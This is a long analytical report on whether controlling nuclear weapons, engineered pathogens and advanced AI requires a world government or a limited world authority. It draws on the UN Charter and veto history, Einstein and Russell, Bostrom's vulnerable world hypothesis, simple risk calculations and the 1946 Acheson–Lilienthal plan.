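# World government and the control of powerful technology: is it needed, and could a limited world authority form within a generation?

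## What a world government is, and what a skeleton authority would be

A world government would be a single political authority over all of humanity, able to make binding laws and enforce them, by force if necessary. None has ever existed. Kings, popes and philosophers have proposed one since ancient times, mostly as a way to end war. The proposals became more urgent after the atomic bombings of 1945, when Albert Einstein argued that only a world government with sole control of offensive weapons could keep the peace. People now make similar arguments about engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

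The debate is about whether controlling powerful technology requires a world government, and whether a much smaller world body, with power over only a few dangerous activities, could form within a generation, by about the mid-2050s.

Whether a world government is needed and whether a limited world authority could form are separate questions, and their answers can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) separates objections about whether a world government is feasible from objections about whether it is desirable or necessary. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, the American thinkers Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but they saw no way to create one because the United States and the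 Soviet Union would never agree to it. An authority with a short list of powers would require much less of states than a government would, so it might be possible even if a world government is not. It might also be possible but unnecessary, if ordinary treaties already do the job.

Here, "transformative technology" means technology that can do harm that crosses borders and that nobody can undo. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which covers anything that remakes the economy, such as steam power or electricity. If the harm stays within one country, that country's government can deal with it. If it crosses borders but can be repaired, as with much river pollution, states have time to negotiate, fail and try again. But if the harm both spreads and lasts, even a well-governed country can suffer permanently from a mistake made elsewhere. Nuclear war fits this description, and so does an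 engineered pathogen that spreads easily between people. Whether advanced AI fits is more disputed. Those who think it does mostly fear systems that escape human control or give one group overwhelming power over everyone else.

### World state, federation, skeleton authority, global governance

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* uses "world government" to cover both formal world states and much looser schemes of cooperation. That is too broad for this report, since many people want more cooperation but firmly oppose a world state.

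The strictest definition of a world state comes from the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*. (The claim in the title is a separate argument, and the definition stands without it.) Wendt started from the sociologist Max Weber's account of the state and gave it four marks:

- A monopoly of organised violence. Those who control armed force cannot decide on its use independently of each other. They always act as a team.
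- Legitimacy. The people who live under this power see its existence and operation as right. An armed gang fails the test, and so does an empire that survives on coercion alone. A monarchy or a communist state can pass it if its subjects accept it.
- Sovereignty, meaning the exclusive right to enforce the law.
- Corporate action. Members see themselves as a "we" and give up some private judgment to it, so the state can pursue goals as a single actor.

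Wendt deliberately chose a hard test, the monopoly of force, because without it somebody could claim that a world state already exists. But his world state could look quite unlike a national one. Countries would keep their own cultures, economies and local politics. They could even keep their armies, as long as some structure could command a collective response and subcontract the fighting to them, perhaps as NATO does. No single person would need to have the last word. States would have to give up sovereignty over security, though, and accept binding decisions about organised violence, even ones they disliked.

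By this standard, Wendt thought the European Union was not far from being a regional state. That seems generous, because the EU is weakest on defence, the criterion that matters most for dangerous weapons. Its members make their own defence decisions, and as *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* observes, the Union could not stop Britain, then a member, from joining the Iraq war.

A world federation is a world state with divided powers. The centre holds the powers that members have handed over, and the members keep the rest. Even a "limited" federation can have extensive powers. In *Federalism and Global Governance*, Avery proposes turning the United Nations (UN) into a federation that can tax, pass laws binding on individuals, and arrest and try political leaders who break them. The legal scholar Richard Falk, who preferred to do without a world government, also set a high minimum for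 one: compulsory settlement of all disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature backed by enforcement, and some central leadership.

A skeleton authority would have binding, enforceable powers over a short list of dangerous activities, and no general power to govern. The list might include enriching uranium for weapons, making certain pathogens, or training AI systems above some size. States would keep control of schools, trade, borders and ordinary crime. *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, a paper on limited world government, concedes that an all-powerful world state would carry an unacceptable risk of tyranny, but points out that this does not count against every limited form. *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear ...* discusses the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's proposal for a Global Safety Authority. This comes fairly close to a skeleton authority, since its main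 justification is the threat of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. But Etzioni also wanted to suppress some secession movements, which is already a step towards governing in general and suggests that an authority's powers may be hard to keep limited.

The world now has global governance, meaning the rules, treaties and organisations through which states cooperate with no government above them. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter described it as "collective organization and regulation without coercion" and preferred it to a world government. Thomas Weiss, who studies the UN, called the existing arrangements "so obviously inadequate". Scholars of international relations call the absence of any authority above states "anarchy". They don't mean disorder, and states under anarchy sign and keep a great many agreements.

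### A scale of powers

In practice, these arrangements differ most in what a world body can do when a government refuses to comply. The scale below, devised for this report, ranks these powers in six steps.

| Step | Power | Example today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A forum for talk | UN General Assembly |
| 2 | Rules that bind only those who consent | Treaties; the International Court of Justice |
| 3 | Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
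| 4 | Binding decisions without each member's consent | UN Security Council sanctions |
| 5 | Enforcement against a great power | None |
| 6 | A monopoly of force | None at world level |

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly. The Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the Assembly discuss almost anything, but on peace and security it can only make recommendations. Its only real power over members is financial. It sets each country's share of the budget, and a country two full years behind on its payments can lose its vote.

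The International Court of Justice belongs on step two because it can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. UN members agree to obey its judgments in their own cases. If the loser refuses, the winner can turn to the Security Council, which need not act. The IAEA goes further in one respect, since its inspectors check what a state is doing with nuclear material instead of taking its word. If they find a violation, they can report it but have no power to stop it.

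The scale ranks how strong a body's powers are, not how many subjects they cover. The General Assembly's powers cover an enormous range of subjects but are very weak. A skeleton authority would have the powers in steps three to five, but only over a few activities. Once states had consented by joining, it could inspect them, rule against them and enforce its rulings, even against the strongest. It would not have the powers in step six, so national armies would remain.

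Step five is the difficult one, because a body without a monopoly of force would have to make a nuclear-armed state obey. Wendt's subcontracting, in which the other members' armies act together, gives part of an answer. But Wendt did not expect anything short of a world state to last, because the danger of "rogue" great powers keeps the system unstable and developing until somebody can hold them to account. If he is right, a skeleton authority would be either too weak for its job or an early stage of a world state. Its supporters have to show that strong powers over a few activities can stay confined to them.

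### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council is the closest existing body to a skeleton authority. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms.

Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council first determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then allows it to order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties. If it judges those inadequate, Article 42 allows it to use force by air, sea or land. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions, which makes them binding, and under Article 103 this duty overrides any conflicting treaty. The Charter's usual protection of a state's domestic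 affairs does not block enforcement measures.

The Council has no police, so its decisions take effect through national law. Australia's *Charter of the United Nations Act 1945*, for example, allows the Governor-General to issue regulations to give effect to Council measures that do not involve armed force. Article 43 of the Charter was meant to give the Council troops on call. Members promised to provide them under special agreements, to be negotiated "as soon as possible", but more than eighty years later no state has concluded one. When the Council authorises force, it relies on whichever states are willing to fight.

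Even so, the Council has real authority over states that have not agreed to its decisions. During the Cold War it imposed mandatory sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, from 1966 and a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. The current sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise ballistic missile development, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*.

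Article 27 limits the Council's power. A decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any one of the five can block it by voting against. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully, but not when it votes on enforcement. A permanent member may therefore veto a proposal to enforce the law against itself. The veto also covers suspension and expulsion from the UN, which need the Council's recommendation. Removing the veto would require a Charter amendment, which under Article 108 cannot take effect until all five have ratified it. The Council can thus bind the other 188 members on step four, but it cannot reach step five.

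*Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the organisation Security Council Report, recounts how the great powers made the veto their condition for founding the UN. The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had given every member of its council a veto, and the United States had never joined. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told objecting delegates that they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, and tore up his own copy of the draft. There is also a serious argument for the veto, which anyone designing a skeleton authority has to answer. Enforcement against a great power could mean war with that power, and the veto lets each of the five permanent members stop the others before a vote commits them to such a war.

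As of 7 April 2026, *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 156 vetoes by the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by the United Kingdom, 22 by China and 18 by France. These vetoes blocked 265 proposals. France and Britain have cast none since December 1989. The other three have used the veto more often in recent years, with Security Council Report counting 47 vetoes between 2015 and 2024, against 36 in the previous 25 years.

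Permanent members also use the veto to shield friends. The United States has mostly done so for Israel, and Russia vetoed 18 drafts on Syria after the civil war began there in 2011. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring the Iran sanctions for another year. Eleven members voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain's ambassador said afterwards that the sanctions still bind every UN member, while Russia and China hold that they lapsed in October 2025. The committee that should oversee the sanctions has no chair and cannot work. A permanent member can therefore weaken a binding decision long after the Council has made it, by blocking the monitoring needed to enforce it.

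The other UN members can do little about a veto except discuss it. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, and it debated the Iran vote on 1 October. This procedure guarantees a public discussion but does not override the veto, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. On 30 October Russia vetoed again, blocking a draft resolution on Western Sahara. Britain warned that this put the deployment of the UN mission there at risk, according to Newsroom America's *UK Condemns Russia's Veto of UN Western Sahara Resolution* (2026).

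### Four positions, and where they part

One camp holds that dangerous technology requires a world government, because as long as sovereign states keep the means of mass destruction, one of them will eventually use them. A second camp would settle for a skeleton authority, because it thinks the danger comes from a few activities and the authority would need power only over those. A third thinks that treaties, inspection and the caution that rivals impose on each other are enough, and that states would refuse anything stronger anyway. A fourth regards world government as the greater danger. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, written by a supporter of free migration, argues that people could hardly escape a global state's authority, whereas today they can leave a bad government for a better one. Some people hold more than one of these views. Fear of a global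 tyranny, for example, is a good reason both to prefer treaties and to want any world authority kept small.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The camps disagree about what the record of nuclear and biological arms control shows, especially how much of its success was luck. They also disagree about whether any arrangement short of a world state can restrain a great power, and how long states take to hand over authority without being conquered. Some think a world authority first needs a shared political community, perhaps even a shared language, while others think a common danger is enough. Another dispute is whether powerful AI will push governments into an agreement or let one state or company impose its will without one.

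## The case that dangerous technology requires a world government

The argument for a world government starts from a technology that can destroy cities or whole countries. No higher authority protects states from each other, so each has to prepare for the worst that a rival might do. Those preparations alarm the rival, which makes its own, and both end up in more danger. A treaty won't break the cycle if nobody can enforce it, because a state that disarms while its rival cheats may not survive. On this reasoning, the danger ends only when one common power holds all the weapons.

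The argument doesn't assume that any government is aggressive, because two governments that both want peace can still arm against each other. Neither can be sure what the other intends, or who will be running it in ten years. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. If they are right about how it works, better leaders and friendlier relations help only for a while.

### "One World or None"

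Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, made the general case in *The Anatomy of Peace*, published shortly before the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. He argued that groups in contact fight when there is no law above them and stop when they come under a common law. He thought people were wrong to look for the causes of war in things like economics or ideology. Cities and feudal lords had fought one another until larger states took away their power to do so, and he argued that nations would keep fighting until a higher authority took away theirs.

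Twelve days after Hiroshima, The Nation published *Atom Bomb* (1945) with the subtitle "One World or None". Einstein, like Reves, thought the problem was older than the bomb, because war was inevitable as long as powerful nations stayed sovereign. Atomic energy had only made the problem more urgent, he said in an interview quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. He therefore wanted the United States to give the secret of the bomb to a new world government that both superpowers would help to found, rather than to the UN or the Soviet Union, as Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported.

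Einstein argued that nothing weaker than a world government would work. Open Culture's *When Albert Einstein Championed the Creation of a One World Government (1945)* (2017) reproduces a passage in which he predicted that no nation would give treaties more than "lip service" while it considered atomic arms vital to its security. That prediction can be tested against the record of arms control since then. His case did not depend on the threat of extinction, since he thought atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but leave enough thinking people to start again, according to a New Zealand newspaper of October 1945.

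The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was still writing his first article on the bomb, *The Atomic Bomb*, when he heard about Nagasaki. In it, Russell (1945) argued that either war or civilization must end. He thought ending war would require an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would control all uranium, take over the existing bombs and the plants that made them, and keep enough armed force to guard them all. He thought nobody could resist such a body, so wars would cease, apart perhaps from a few brief revolts.

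Russell's authority is narrower than a world government because he gave it a single job. But it ranks near the top of the scale of powers, and because nobody could resist it, it could take on other jobs at any time.

Russell immediately called his own plan Utopian, because he thought the United States and the Soviet Union would each refuse to pool their arms and insist on keeping the means to exterminate the other. He liked his alternative less but still preferred it to the end of civilized life. The United States could use its temporary lead to force disarmament on every country that refused a close military alliance with it. This might take "one or two wars", which he expected to be short and end in American victory. He doubted that the United States would do it, because it respected international justice too much. Failing that, he hoped that one power would come out of the next world war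 strong enough to keep the peace everywhere.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own, and a short, one-sided atomic war was no longer something anyone could count on. Russell nevertheless kept to his general view. Overcoming Bias' *Is World Government Inevitable?* quotes at length from his essay "The Future of Mankind" (1950), in which he gave three possible outcomes by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable:

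- the end of human life, and perhaps of all life on Earth;
- a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population;
- a single world government with a monopoly of all the major weapons.

Russell was sure that creating a world government would take force, or at least the threat of it, though most supporters of the idea hoped for friendly negotiation. He wanted the English-speaking nations to offer every country an alliance with pooled armed forces, and to win over hesitant countries with economic and military help. Once the alliance was strong enough, it should threaten to outlaw any great power that still refused to join, and treat that power as a public enemy if it held out. He recognised that this could lead to war. He also expected the first world government to be oppressive, but thought that government had nearly always come before liberty.

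None of Russell's three outcomes had happened by the end of the century. There were several nuclear-armed states, no world government, and no nuclear attack since Nagasaki. This counts against his forecast, but less so if the world was lucky to avoid nuclear war. One estimate, based on a record of near misses, puts the chance that the two superpowers would avoid nuclear war at below 50%. President John F. Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis alone had carried a risk of between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the risk was very low throughout, which would mean that Russell proposed a war to remove a small danger.

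### The vulnerable world hypothesis

All of this was about one weapon, which only a large industrial state could build. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) extends the argument to technologies that nobody has invented yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, so their current strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black one.

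Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, nobody could have ruled this out. A government that learned of it might ban nuclear physics, but students dismissed from their courses would guess the reason, and foreign scientists would discover the method independently. It might instead try to confiscate glass and batteries, but these are everywhere. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen. In reality, a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people had no control over the physics.

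His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which today would be over a billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

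- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop a person or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

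"Semi-anarchic" covers more than the anarchy of international relations, because it includes each state's imperfect control over its own citizens. Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be devastating under these conditions:

- In "easy nukes" (Type 1), destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about. The harder the weapon is to make, the more damage each use has to do to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilization probably would not.
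- In "safe first strike" (Type 2a), powerful actors have a strong incentive to use a devastating weapon. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would survive, so fear alone could have driven either to attack.
- In "worse global warming" (Type 2b), huge numbers of people each gain a little from doing slight harm, and the harm adds up. His example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.
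- In "surprising strangelets" (Type 0), a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people go ahead with it. A physics experiment might turn the planet into an exotic form of matter. Analysis gives this a negligible chance, but analysis can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons from a bomb test called Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

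If nuclear weapons were easy to make, preventive policing would be needed. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die, so the state would have to catch every plot before anyone could act on it. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers step in. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

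Policing of this kind would do little to prevent a safe first strike, because the danger comes from the state itself. A government with perfect control over its citizens might even fight more effectively. The remedy is a global body that can prohibit every state from using the technology and inspect as intrusively as necessary. Worse global warming would also require a body that can compel states to do their part, but it would not require constant surveillance, since emissions take years to build up and a government can punish polluters afterwards.

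A pathogen that a single person could make and release would require both remedies. A country that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for privacy, would endanger all the others. Neither remedy does much to prevent an experiment that might create strangelets, because the people in charge would approve it themselves.

Bostrom does not conclude that the world needs a government. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, and warns readers not to infer that they are small. The global capacity he wants would only have to settle disputes that could end in devastation, and a single dominant superpower could in theory supply it. A world state is therefore only one of the bodies that could hold the powers he argues for.

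### What the number of actors does to the risk

A simple calculation shows how the risk of catastrophe grows as a weapon spreads to more actors. If each of *n* actors has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any one year, and these risks are independent and constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*).

Nine states have nuclear weapons. If each had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one over 25 years would be 1 − 0.999^225, or about 20%. The 0.1% is an illustration, as nobody knows the real figure. With 1,000 such actors, the chance of a catastrophe would be 63% in the first year alone, and the chance of avoiding one for all 25 years would be about one in 70 billion.

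| Actors | Yearly chance for each | Chance of catastrophe in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 9 | 1% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | more than 99.99% |

For nine states, the chance of disaster depends almost entirely on the yearly chance assumed for each, and estimates of that can easily be off by a factor of ten either way. With 1,000 actors, disaster remains very likely even if the yearly chance is cut tenfold. This is the strongest part of the case for controlling who can get hold of a weapon. But a laboratory or a small firm may be much less likely to cause a disaster than a nuclear-armed state. If each of the 1,000 had a one-in-a-million yearly chance, the total chance over 25 years would be 2.5%.

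The risk rises so sharply from nine actors to 1,000 because the calculation treats each actor's risk as independent. If all the actors instead shared one risk, for example because only a general war involving all of them could cause a catastrophe, the chance over 25 years would be about 2.5%, however many actors there were. Nuclear risk lies between these extremes. A crisis between Washington and Moscow is one event, and counting it once for each capital overstates the danger. Independence is a much better assumption for solitary bioterrorists, since one person's plot doesn't depend on a conflict with the others.

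The claim that catastrophe must come sooner or later assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If each of the nine states keeps its 0.1% yearly chance for a century, the cumulative risk reaches 59% and keeps rising towards 100%. If the chance instead falls by a tenth each year, because of better safeguards or calmer relations, the cumulative risk is 8% after 25 years and never passes 9%. Einstein and Russell both wrote as if the risk would not fall while states remained sovereign, which may be true but doesn't follow from sovereignty alone.

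A world government would replace nine states with one actor, which could still cause a catastrophe through civil war, accident or misuse. If its yearly chance of doing so were about 0.9%, it would be no safer than the nine states. If the danger came from 1,000 private actors instead, a world government would reduce their number only if it could police them, which would again require Bostrom's tags and cameras.

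### Which risks a world system would lower

War is only one of the dangers that rivalry between states makes worse. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) consider the risk of human extinction more generally, and whether it will ever fall. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If that rate continued for a thousand years, the cumulative chance would be 84%. Jebari and Adler argue that some world system of governance will probably emerge and lower the rate in three ways.

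A world government would make war between great powers less likely. Some proponents think only a war of that size could kill everyone, and that even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, probably would not.

A world government would also reduce peacetime competition between great powers. States that feel threatened build dangerous technology quickly and carelessly. The Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. Jebari and Adler expect the same haste in a race to build AI.

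Finally, it would make cooperation easier. It could penalise countries that leave the costs to others, and it could build trust. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the danger in a world without trusted global institutions. It would also free some of the money that states spend on arms, which came to $2.4 trillion in 2023. Their analysis by risk comes down to this:

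| Risk | What makes it worse now | What a world system would change |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war and nuclear winter | Great-power war; arms races | Less war and less military rivalry |
| Severe global warming | Free riding; distrust; lack of money | Shared costs, more trust, lower arms spending |
| AI | Arms races; too little global regulation | Less rivalry, common rules, more trust |
| Biological weapons | Use in war; arms races; too little regulation | Less war and rivalry, common rules, more trust |
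| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Poor coordination; distrust of the defences | A joint response, more trust |
| Pandemics | Local conflicts; disinformation; vaccine hoarding | Less rivalry, a joint response, more trust |

The table shows that many dangers stem from rivalry and distrust, but it gives no numbers, and Jebari and Adler concede that it is hard to predict how much the risks would fall. Part of their conclusion is also true by definition, because they define a world system of governance as institutions that, among other things, significantly reduce the risk of war between states. Their definition covers a voluntary union of sovereign states as well as a centralised world state, so the argument can't show that a centralised state is necessary.

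The philosopher David Thorstad suggested that a world state would do little about extinction, because its main advantage would be an interest in protecting everyone. The United States already has an interest in protecting about 4% of humanity, so a world state's incentive would be only some 20 times larger. Jebari and Adler give a good reply, that the benefit comes from changing how states interact. A government with no more interest in preventing extinction than today's governments have would still be safer if it had no rival to race against.

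They think a world system, if one emerges at all, will take a few centuries, and Wendt guessed that a world state would take about 200 years. Either would come too late to help with a dangerous technology that arrives before the 2050s.

### Lesser remedies, and the danger of getting there

The argument so far shows that a world of armed sovereign states is dangerous. To show that this danger requires a world government, supporters of one also have to rule out weaker remedies and show that building a world state is safer than leaving things as they are.

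The philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave an early reason to have national governments but not a world government. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people without a government are so miserable that they have to create one. But he thought the lack of a government above states was easier to bear, because each state still protects its subjects' work and trade, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Nuclear weapons badly weaken this argument, since a state that can't stop a missile can't protect its subjects' work either. They don't weaken his other point, that leagues of states can be useful even when no power stands above the states.

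Deterrence is the obvious remedy short of world government, and it works better with some weapons than others. According to Bostrom, nuclear strategists widely believe that relations between the superpowers became more stable by the mid-1960s, once both could strike back after an attack. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* objects that deterrence can't be relied on for ever, because a warning system may fail or a leader may panic. That is fair, but it concerns the very long run and assumes that the risk never falls. Better warning systems and fewer weapons would reduce the risk without any change in sovereignty.

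Bostrom considers the alternatives and finds none that works in general. Halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing only the dangerous branches while speeding up protective ones would gain time. Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, since for many such weapons a handful of users would be enough. Secrecy fails once someone else makes the same discovery, and restricting materials fails if they are available everywhere.

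But Bostrom asks these remedies to protect against every black ball that might be in the urn, which is a very hard test. A remedy for one known technology has to do much less. Restricting materials is very useful against a bomb made of enriched uranium, even though it would be useless against one made of glass and batteries. Bostrom himself recommends several such measures, including background checks for staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA, instead of selling DNA-making machines to anyone. He replies that these measures cover only some cases, and that a new danger might give only days or hours of warning, while an institution takes years to build. That's a serious point about unknown technologies, but he hasn't shown that a world government is necessary for the ones people already worry about.

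An older objection is that creating a world government could itself be dangerous. In 1756 the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau considered a plan for a federation of Europe and judged it perfectly rational, but he thought only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages. Russell's proposal closely fits this description.

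In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), Einstein complained that nothing since the first bomb had made the world safer from war. He wanted no member of a world government to have the right to secede, and he admitted that this risked civil war. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he wrote that world government was certain to come in time, and that the open question was how much would be lost in reaching it. If it came after another world war, he thought the victor would impose it.

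The earlier arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much risk would be worth taking to create a world state. Suppose that a world state takes 15 years to form and then completely removes the danger from the nine nuclear states. Over 25 years, it would remove only the last ten years of risk, which comes to about 9%. If the effort to create it carries a greater chance of catastrophe than that, the world is safer without it. Over a full century, the same calculation would justify an attempt with a 53% chance of catastrophe.

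If the risk from leaving things alone never falls, then the longer the period one considers, the more danger one can justify accepting now. This can make a preventive war look prudent. By this reasoning, Russell was ready in 1950 to accept a war with a nuclear-armed power to prevent a later one that has not happened.

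## The case for a small authority over dangerous technology alone

Supporters of a small authority think that a world government would take far more power from states than the danger requires. They argue that because only a few industrial processes produce the material for a nuclear bomb, a world body with enforceable control over those processes could leave all other powers of government with states.

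A small authority can work only if the dangerous activities are few, hard to hide and easy to tell apart from harmless ones. If anyone could make the weapon from ordinary materials, as in Bostrom's example of glass and batteries, the authority would have to watch everybody and would soon grow large.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

The first full design for such an authority came from the United States government. In January 1946 the Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, who worked on the study almost full time for seven weeks and toured the plants and laboratories behind the first bombs. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, chaired the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, and three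 business executives. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed that a world authority should own the raw materials and run the dangerous plants itself. Historians call their plan the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

The consultants had first considered having nations promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check, but they decided unanimously that this could not work on its own. A reactor that makes electricity can also make plutonium, so a nation could lawfully do most of the work towards a bomb, and inspectors would have to judge how it intended to use the plutonium. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Few able scientists would want such a job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon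 fail to recognise a new kind of factory. Worst of all, a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

So Barnard and colleagues kept inspection but changed what inspectors would look for. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Nations could not do any of these things for any purpose. An inspector who found a uranium mine that the authority did not run would not need to ask what the ore was for, because opening the mine would itself be a violation.

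This is the cleverest idea in the plan, and it applies well beyond atomic energy. A banned activity is far easier to detect than the misuse of a permitted one. But the plan also depended on favorable natural facts. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both occur only in particular geological conditions, which narrows the search. The consultants admitted that the problem would have been vastly harder if clay or iron had also worked.

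They left many activities to nations and companies. Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive tracers freely, and universities could run small research reactors under licence. Nations could run large power reactors if they used "denatured" fuel, which contains other isotopes that make it useless for a bomb until someone removes them. The consultants thought a nation that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

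Even so, the authority would have run a very large business. Fuel for the safe reactors has to come from dangerous ones, which also produce power, so the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to remain an international monopoly. They also knew the line between safe and dangerous would move as the science advanced, and wanted the authority to keep re-examining it.

They were right to expect this. Questions about denaturing arose soon after the report came out on 28 March 1946. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called the project's leading scientists together to consider how much safety the method gave, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Bomb designers can use plutonium from ordinary power reactors, so denaturing plutonium gives much less protection than the consultants hoped, though the method still works well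 for uranium. To correct such a mistake, an authority must be able to revise its own list of powers, but it could also use that ability to expand them.

Barnard and colleagues gave their authority no army. They assumed that a nation could seize the plants on its territory whenever it liked, and that UN guards could offer little more than a token defence. For protection, they relied on spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries. A nation that seized its share would immediately alarm the others and would gain little, because its rivals could take over similar plants on their own soil. The other nations would then have to decide, "alone or in concert", how to respond.

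On the scale of powers, this authority would have gone further than inspection because it would have owned the dangerous plants. It would have stopped short of step five because it could not itself have forced a great power to obey. It would mainly have provided a clear and early warning. If it suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might have had to persuade a body such as the International Court of Justice to ask the host country for access.

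### What Baruch changed, and why Moscow refused

President Truman had the financier Bernard Baruch present the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority and its monopoly but put much more emphasis on punishment. A country that broke the rules would face penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, which on paper was step five.

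Baruch's proposal to remove the veto would have changed less than it seems to, although a ban does look worthless if a great power can veto its enforcement. Punishing the Soviet Union for seizing the plants on its territory could still have meant war, and a UN vote would not have made that war any easier to fight. The other powers could have acted on the warning without a vote, as the consultants had intended. But the proposal did show the Soviet government that it could be lawfully punished by a body in which the United States and its friends had most of the votes. Russell, who at first had hopes for the plan, later wrote that the Soviet Union was suspicious "not without reason", because it knew that the UN could almost always outvote it.

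The order of the steps was at least as large an obstacle. Barnard and colleagues wanted control to begin with raw materials, continue with production plants, and reach the weapons last. Under their plan, the United States could keep making bombs after the authority started work, until the American government decided to stop. The consultants also assured their readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the effort collapsed halfway.

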